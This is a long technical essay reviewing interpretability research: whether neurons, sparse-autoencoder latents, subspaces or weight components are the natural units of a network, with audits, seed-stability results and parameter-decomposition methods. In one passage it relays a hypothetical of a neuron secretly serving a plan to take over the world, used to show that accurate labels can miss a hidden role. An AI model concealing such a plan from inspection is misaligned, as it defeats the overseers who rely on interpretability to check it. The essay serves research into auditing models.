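Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata has since qualified the claim, revising the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. That leaves open how much of the neuron's response the shape explains. If a cat's face excites the neuron more than a bare V of the same size and position, then the neuron also responds to something else about cats, and "V shape" summarizes it well but doesn't fully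 describe it.

He extends this reading to many more neurons. Olah and colleagues had found that a car detector's signal was spread in the next layer over neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, which they interpreted as superposition. Cammarata now counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, such as facing left, which cars, dogs and other objects can share. On this account, the apparent dog detectors received the car signal because they detect a pose that the car was in.

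### How a neuron acquires several meanings

For cases that don't come down to one shared property, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops further meanings from it during training. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

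A neuron can also seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things because the observer doesn't see what they have in common. In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding people can't read. The addresses decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also gave "pr".

Under superposition, a network does best to combine meanings in one neuron that rarely occur at the same time, whether or not they're alike, whereas under recursive generalization it combines meanings it treats as similar. One could test this by taking many neurons with two meanings and measuring whether the two are more alike than randomly paired meanings. One could also look at copies of the network saved during training, where recursive generalization implies that "diy" should appear after "iy" and before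 "do it yourself".

Without tests of this kind, it is too easy to call things related. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, but a chain of five or six reasonable steps can connect almost any two things. Some of the labels are also very specific. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Such a label is much more impressive if it predicts the neuron's response to new text than if someone wrote it to fit the examples at hand.

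### What the audits counted

The essay's most widely repeated numbers are about how many neurons people can now understand. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 per cent of them. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

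The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and score the prediction against the real activations. The 1.7 per cent are the neurons whose explanations scored above a threshold. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, either because GPT-4 didn't find the meaning or because the meaning doesn't predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The V-shape neuron would presumably have been difficult for both reasons.

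For Qwen3-32B, an open model released in 2025, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A pole is one of the two signs a neuron's activation can take. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

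Counting poles makes sense for gated neurons, since positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the residual stream. But it also makes a high score easier to reach. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to Texas and its negative pole to past-tense verbs. The audit would count two poles with one job each, even though the neuron has two unrelated jobs.

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures differ in the model, what was counted and the standard for success. thezvi, whose verdict on the essay is broadly favourable, makes the same point. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is better because it keeps the model fixed, but the standard still changed as the tools improved. Separating the two effects would require running the 2023 test on the new labels. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary, and IBTimes UK described the technical companion paper as still to come.

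### One meaning, and all of the meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the field's overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objects that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata thinks we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network doesn't separate them.

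This is partly a dispute about words, but it matters for interventions. If "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, switching it off affects both, however natural the grouping. A researcher who wants to change the model's response to only one needs a finer unit than the neuron, or a second neuron that distinguishes the two.

Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to identify some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. The label "pointed objects" would be accurate but would not reveal the neuron's role in the plan.

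Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself. Once we have labels for most neurons, each new label has to be consistent with the labels of that neuron's inputs and outputs, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept, such as deception, from unlabeled neurons. The strongest form of his hope is that neurons might be most of what we need for interpretability, which he calls highly speculative.

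Other researchers are more critical of the essay. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group, put the share of a leading model's inner workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01 per cent. That estimate may be compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons but 32 billion weights, and a label describing when a neuron fires doesn't explain how thousands of weights cause it to fire, or what the rest of the network does with the result.

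An account based only on neurons also omits part of a transformer, because attention heads and the residual stream have no neurons. In a model with the proportions of GPT-2, a third of each layer's weights are in attention. In the Dallas example, such an account might identify the neurons that write "Texas", but it would have no unit for the step that moves information about "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

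Even inside MLP layers, a neuron can matter without its activations showing what it does. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, neuron 692 in layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B had the largest effect of any single neuron on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the answer options. Across the questions, the activations of the 12 selected neurons typically varied by only 0.12 around an average size of about 2.5. If a neuron is about equally active on every question, a list of the texts that activate it most won't explain why the answers depend on it.

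### How many neurons recur

The most direct evidence on whether neurons recur comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others over the same 100 million tokens. Searching all pairs makes the order of the neurons irrelevant, and rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change its correlations, so neither symmetry affects the comparison.

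With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for any neuron will correlate with it fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the best match among random mixtures of neurons, and counted a neuron as universal only if its matches among real neurons were much better. Depending on the model, 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Gurnee and colleagues also identified recurring roles from the weights. Some neurons switch off particular attention heads, others adjust the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, and others raise or lower the logits of a specific set of tokens.

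A figure of 1 to 5 per cent is evidence against the neuron as a unit that recurs, although one-to-one matching is a strict test. One network might have a single neuron for V shapes, while a second has one for V shapes that point up and one for those that point down. Neither of these two would correlate strongly with the first network's neuron, even though together they detect the same shapes.

This figure can be compared with Cammarata's. If about 70 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning and at most 5 per cent of neurons in its smaller relatives have a close partner in another seed, then most readable neurons probably have no such partner. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but readability does not imply recurrence. Two networks could each divide the world into sensible categories and still draw the boundaries in different places, as two languages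 do with colours.

Cammarata also argues that neurons in bigger models respond to narrower concepts, which makes them easier to recognise. Narrower neurons might match better across seeds, because there are fewer ways to draw the boundaries of "diy" than of "things to do with hobbies". But a larger network also has more ways to divide the same material, so they might match worse. We can't tell from the GPT-2 result which is true of current models.

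A high correlation shows that two neurons respond to the same text, but they may still have different effects, so it doesn't establish cross-seed causal transfer either. For example, two neurons in different networks might both fire on "Texas", but one might raise the logit of "Austin" and the other the logit of "Houston".

### Groups of twelve

A single neuron seldom determines an answer, so demonstrations tend to use groups. Goodfire's essay describes a demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". According to Yavuz, removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

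Yavuz designed the experiment on two-step questions to find out how much of such a group is necessary. It used three models of 1 to 2 billion weights. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. To choose the 12, Yavuz estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, measured the 300 most promising individually, and took the six with the strongest measured effects, plus the next six by estimated effect. Copying in their activations from the first-step question flipped 28 of 32 answers. It typically raised the logit of the first-step answer (such as "Simba") by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer (such as "Scar") by 3.7.

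Hardly any of the flips needed the whole group. The smallest subset that could flip the answer ranged from one neuron to eight. For the *Lion King* question it was four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which could flip the answer on its own.

These alternatives were more common when the model originally favored its answer by a small margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results and presents the pattern as exploratory. It makes sense, though, because a small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome. Whether a group looks indispensable therefore depends partly on the size of the original margin.

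The neurons within a group acted largely independently. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect noticeably different from the sum of their separate effects, though larger subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. This is mildly reassuring about hidden combinations like the one with socks, but only for the neurons tested. Yavuz had mostly selected those for having strong effects alone, a method that could easily have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

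"Transferable" in Yavuz's title refers to other prompts in the same model. Yavuz tested the same 12 neurons on rephrased versions of the question, and the subsets ranked almost exactly as before, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The neurons had much less effect on a different two-step question. Patching them from that question's own first step removed only 9 to 18 per cent of the margin, compared with 150 to 190 per cent on the original question (anything above 100 flips the answer).

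The group of neurons from the capital-cities experiment carried over to new questions much better. Setting them to zero on ten capital questions that had not been used to select them cut the margin by 24 per cent, close to the original 27. Yet these neurons showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. An experiment across seeds could have the same problem, since a generic signal may be the easiest kind to carry from one network to another.

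Yavuz did not compare networks trained from different seeds. The three models come from different families, and Yavuz selected 12 new neurons in each, so the results show that the procedure works in all three, not that the same neurons recur. To test whether the neurons recur, one could select 12 in network A, use unrelated text to find the most correlated partner of each in network B, patch the partners and compute T. The GPT-2 figures suggest that this test would often fail for lack of partners. If 5 per cent of neurons have a partner, a random group of 12 contains 0.6 such neurons on average, and more than half of these groups contain none. Neurons with large effects may recur more often than the rest, but that would have to be measured.

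## The case for directions and sparse features

If directions are the units of computation, a network represents "Texas" by adding some amount of a particular vector to its activations. This view also applies to the residual stream, which has directions but no neurons.

The formal version of the view is the linear representation hypothesis. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) summarises it as the claim that language models encode high-level attributes of their input linearly, as directions. Researchers can then change a model's behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its activations instead of adjusting single neurons.

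Most people who hold this view also think that each direction is active on few inputs, since most sentences have nothing to do with Texas. Rotating the residual stream preserves such units, because the "Texas" vector rotates with everything else. But a layer contains infinitely many directions, and nothing in the weights marks the ones that matter.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

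A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of latent activations z, and rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in h. The list is usually many times longer than h. The function σ is either ReLU or TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

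loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents. S(z) is often the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. TopK doesn't need a penalty because it fixes the number of active latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the activations in proportion.

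Reconstruction alone would not determine which list of directions to use. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and its activation is (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a fern, which never appear together. A list of these two directions reconstructs each activation exactly, using one latent with a value of 1. A list of (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs each activation exactly, but it needs two latents each time, and their values add up to 1.41. Only the sparsity term, which is lower for the first list, distinguishes the two.

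If cats and ferns always appear together, the result is the opposite. The activation is always (1, 1), which takes two latents and a total of 2 on the first list, but one latent and a total of 1.41 on the second. Sparsity selects the list that gives the shortest descriptions. The entries on that list are the network's own features only if the features are rare and don't depend on each other too much.

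Even with the right list, an activation can have several equally short descriptions. In the scheme that stored six things in four neurons, a cat and a trumpet together activate all four neurons equally, and so do a car and a loaf of bread, or a fern and a clock, so three different pairs of latents explain the same activation perfectly.

Mathematicians measure this risk by the coherence of a list, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. Both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) name low coherence as a condition for recovering a unique sparse description. A standard guarantee is that a description with s active latents is the only one that short if

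s < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

where μ is the coherence. The six-feature scheme has μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time, as the cat and the trumpet illustrate. No list of 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small can have a coherence below about 0.035. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active latents, while researchers often allow such an SAE 64. Descriptions can be unique beyond this limit, but we can't take it for granted.

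*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adds that an SAE's simple encoder is probably too weak to find the sparsest description even when the list of directions is known. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses one remedy, which is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE while forcing the directions towards right angles with each other. This makes the features identifiable, but they are features of the modified model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, warns against assuming that an SAE reveals a unique feature basis.

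### Missing latents and composite latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small.

To test completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the latent captures information it lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already represented. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared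 with 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE.

A longer list of latents is more complete, but its latents are not atomic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it describes a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The longer list gives sparser descriptions, so training favours it even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

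To look for such composites, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

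This shows that many latents have meaningful parts, but not that the network uses those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. A stronger test would remove the German part from that direction and check whether the model then gets his nationality wrong but his profession right.

### Two autoencoders on one network

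The remaining property is uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to train the SAE. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30 per cent of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for one with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

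Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would want to know about.

The 30 per cent figure depends on how the SAEs are designed, trained and compared. Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94 per cent of latents between SAEs of the same size, but they used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose attribute similar results in earlier work to the use of fewer latents and of ReLU with an L1 penalty, which they also found more stable than TopK. They found that longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. They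 explain the differences between seeds by saying that the loss has many local optima and that the starting point determines which one training reaches.

### Different axes in the same plane

We can't tell from an overall percentage whether the latents that fail to recur matter. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent of runs.

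The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Switching off unstable ones barely changed either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many to make up for their firing less often. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still matter a lot for some rare kind of prompt. Typical unstable latents responded to spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose.

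Stability also depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The most stable SAE reconstructs the activations least well, so part of its stability may come from leaving out whatever is hard to capture consistently. But Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE without making reconstruction worse, by pooling latents from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly training the resulting set.

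They attribute the unstable latents to different SAEs choosing different axes in the same subspace (a flat region such as a plane). If the network's activations point in every direction in a plane equally often, an SAE needs at least three latents to cover it, because latent activations can't be negative. One SAE might use latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both need two latents, with activations of 1.15 and 0.58, to represent an activation of length 1 at 30 degrees. At 0 degrees the first SAE needs one latent and the second needs two, while at 60 degrees the reverse is true.

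The two lists span the same plane and, averaged over it, are equally accurate and equally sparse, so their loss is the same. But each latent on the first list is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours on the second, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations with 32 coordinates. They made each activation by adding 8 of 100 known features. Twenty of the 100 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly, and these reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they spanned a similar region in each run.

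In this experiment, though, the true units were the 20 separate features in the data, not the plane, and the SAEs failed to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the features by clustering corrected activations, a method that relied on knowing how many there were.

The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 450 to 500, meaning they spread over the equivalent of that many of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59 per cent of the variance of unrelated vectors, so a large overlap between runs is unsurprising. A better sign of shared structure is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every latent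 unstable would score around 0.2. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that a choice of axes may not explain every unstable latent.

### Crowded latents and smaller lists

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with close neighbours in the same SAE were more likely to be stable across training runs. They had expected the opposite, as one might if unstable latents come from regions with many interchangeable directions. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M for each of three values of k, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64 per cent were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. At k = 256, more than two thirds of the latents never fired, and only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

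A latent's crowding is its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours on the same list. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82 per cent of the time. How often a latent fired was a much worse guide to its stability, at 61 per cent. Crowded regions may be important enough that many latents form there in every run.

Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. This is good evidence that the stable latents recur, and that their matches are not accidents of crowded regions, where some direction on the other list is bound to lie nearby. It is little help in judging Gerasimov and colleagues' account of the unstable latents, because a shared subspace need not be crowded. In the plane with three latents, for example, each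 is 120 degrees from the next and none recurs.

Another approach is to train SAEs differently. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the penalty eliminated about 90 per cent of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

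Steering also worked more often. Jedryszek and Crook added a latent's direction while the model wrote text, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's described meaning. This succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. But the 13.0 per cent excludes 115 of the 300 latents they sampled from the penalised SAE, because those had no valid description. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to 8.0 per cent, too close to 6.3 to rule out chance. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to check.

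Lim and colleagues worked on the same layer of the same model as Jedryszek and Crook, but more than half of their latents had a match at k = 64 and 128. Without the penalty, fewer than 10 per cent of Jedryszek and Crook's live latents passed even the looser test on decoder directions. The lists of latents differed in length, and the training recipes may have differed in ways that matter. In Lim and colleagues' runs, among latents that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. A stability figure therefore reflects the SAE and its training at least as much as the network.

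### A proposed standard for the whole list

Researchers have judged SAEs by many measures without agreeing on what the measures are for. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a goal, which is that the latents should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, every concept would have one latent and every latent one concept. They derive five criteria from this:

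- no two latents duplicate each other
- the list covers all the relevant concepts
- each latent has a single meaning
- no latent is dead
- only a few latents are active on any input.

The proposal is useful because it judges a list of latents as a whole, and checking each latent separately can miss problems with the set. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia 160M. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fired together. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of the same test word, "aim", by about 0.6. Zhang and Wang call this sharding, because the SAE has split one direction among several latents that fire in different contexts.

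Sharding also complicates the stability results. If these two latents came from different SAEs, a comparison of decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same feature, even though they respond to different words. Lim and colleagues' check on activations suggests such false matches are uncommon. But a latent has a condition for firing and an effect when it fires, and two latents can match on one but not the other.

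Their broader, more modest finding is that, across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation had somewhat less clear meanings than the rest. Given a latent's description, a language model correctly ranked three texts by activation 61.8 per cent of the time for this quarter and 64.1 per cent for the others (guessing would give 17). A latent with a large share of activation also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the network's output.

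The proposal is incomplete as a definition of a natural unit because its criteria assume a set of concepts at some chosen level of detail. In the example of coloured shapes, the list of six parts and the list of nine combinations can each satisfy all five criteria, depending on whether we count "blue square" as one concept or two. The criteria also don't require agreement between seeds, so two SAEs could both meet them and still disagree. Zhang and Wang say that the criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with a latent.

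### Subspaces as units

If two SAEs span the same plane with different latents, one option is to treat the plane as the unit. Some quantities don't fit along a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents represented the days of the week as a circle. A circle needs a plane, and there is no reason for its axes to point at Monday rather than halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

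A researcher can intervene on a subspace without choosing axes. Let the columns of a matrix Q be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. To copy its content from another run into the current one, we replace h with

h′ = h + QQᵀ(h_other − h)

This changes only the part of h inside the subspace. If we rotate the subspace's axes with a matrix R, Q becomes QR, and QQᵀ becomes QRRᵀQᵀ, which equals QQᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity. For the Dallas prompt, h_other could come from a prompt about California, and the swap would work equally well whichever latents an SAE had placed in the "state" subspace.

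*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a way to divide a whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without specifying any concepts in advance. The subspaces often corresponded to recognisable variables, though some small ones had no clear interpretation. The method starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it may miss a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment. It also assumes that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces, which may not hold in a network with more features than dimensions.

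A subspace has to be small to be useful. The whole residual stream is also a subspace, but swapping all of it explains nothing because it copies everything at once. The unstable latents in GPT-2 span so much of the stream that treating their span as one unit would be nearly as uninformative. The case for subspaces is strongest when a few dimensions are reproducible but the axes within them are not, and when swapping their content changes one thing about the output. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, a plane met the first condition but still contained 20 distinct features, which a researcher who stopped at the plane would have missed.

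### What tool seeds can't establish

All of these stability experiments compare SAEs trained on the activations of a single finished network. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match.

High stability therefore doesn't show that a feature recurs in another network. If network A has memorised the answer to the Dallas question along a particular direction, every SAE trained on A might find that direction, even if network B works out the answer through "Texas" and has no similar direction. Conversely, a structure can recur even when stability is low. If both networks represent the days of the week as the same circle in a plane, two SAEs trained on A may still learn different axes for that plane.

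Matching by cosine similarity doesn't work between A and B either, because their residual streams can be oriented differently. Lim and colleagues note that even within one network, an intervention is needed to tell whether matching latents have the same causal role.

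## The case for components of the weights

When a network reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", the weights carry out the step, and the activations record the state of the residual stream before and after it. Activations last only while the network processes one input, but the weights stay the same across inputs and are all that training changes. On this view, a sparse autoencoder describes what a computation produces, and the unit of computation should instead be a part of the weights.

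Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights as one long vector. Training moves this vector from its random start to its final position, so whatever the network has learned must be in it. They contend that if a network has learned that the sky is blue, for example, a single vector of weights implements that fact, even though many neurons in several layers may help to store it. Removing that vector from the weights should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

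However, weights don't come divided into parts any more than activations do. There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum of others, and which one is useful depends on the inputs. For example, a component that reads a direction no activation ever points in does nothing. The methods below therefore run the network on data to choose their components, so activations still influence the result.

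### Dividing a small layer

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron has incoming weights 2, 1 and 1, and the second has 1, 2 and 1. Only one input is active at a time.

We could divide these weights by neuron, into two pieces, or by input, into three. Either way, the pieces add up to the original weights. When only the first input is active, both neurons respond, so a description by neuron needs both pieces. A description by input needs only the pair of weights (2, 1), because the other pieces multiply inputs that are zero. By this standard, the layer has three parts but only two neurons.

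Counting pieces alone would favor the undivided matrix, since it is a single piece that handles every input. But the matrix has rank two, while the three pieces have rank one, meaning that each reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Braun and colleagues therefore ask for components that are faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (each input needs few of them) and simple (each has low rank and spans few layers).

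### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a list of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as the full weight vector θ. Training repeats four steps:

1. Add up all the components and measure how far the sum is from θ.
2. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
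3. Run the network again with only the k components that contribute most, and compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The losses are

faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c

minimality = D(output with θ, output with the top k components)

simplicity = Σ |λ|^p, over all singular values λ of the active components' matrices

D measures the difference between two outputs. The singular values of a matrix are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that make it up, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1, so one large singular value gets a smaller penalty than several small ones with the same sum. With p = 0.5, a single value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while four values of 1 have a total penalty of 4.

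Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One of these, the toy model of compressed computation, computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The correct decomposition has one component per input, as in the small layer above, and APD found these components with a small error.

APD did so only for a narrow range of settings. The researcher has to choose k, which requires knowing in advance how many components an input needs. If two inputs are usually active together but k allows only one component, APD can match the output only by merging components that should be separate. APD also needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. A thousand components for GPT-2 small would contain 124 billion numbers.

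### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Here v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and u_c is the direction it writes. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while a full matrix takes 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, which is necessary in the small layer because three inputs share two neurons. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) doesn't need a simplicity loss, because the form of a subcomponent already limits its rank.

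SPD also does without k. A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (the network doesn't need it) to 1 (it does). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Besides APD's faithfulness loss, SPD uses

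reconstruction = D(output with W, output with Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ)

importance = Σ |g_c|^p

The method computes the reconstruction loss both with every layer masked and with one layer masked at a time. In the small layer, suppose only the first input is active and the method gives importance 1 to the first piece and 0 to the other two. The random masks then scale only those two pieces, which multiply inputs of zero, so the output stays the same. If the first piece also had importance 0, a mask of 0.4 would shrink its weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, 0.4), and the reconstruction loss would rise.

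Random partial ablation is a stricter test than switching off everything unimportant at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might be wrongly classed as unimportant. Random masks scale them by different amounts, so their contributions no longer cancel and the logit changes.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones where APD struggled. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that, for compressed computation, parameter decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one for each input, after about 2,500 training steps. The paper's variant looks only for components needed for a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix undivided. Given three of the 100 inputs, it found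 exactly three components in about 500 steps.

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed an alternative called local loss landscape decomposition. According to Christensen and Smith's *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it reconstructs gradients instead of weights. For each input, a gradient shows how small changes to the weights would affect the output. The method looks for a short list of directions in weight space, a few of which can be combined to rebuild the gradient for any given input. Its components can have a rank above one. They don't have to add up to the weights, so they describe which changes to the network matter rather than what the network consists of.

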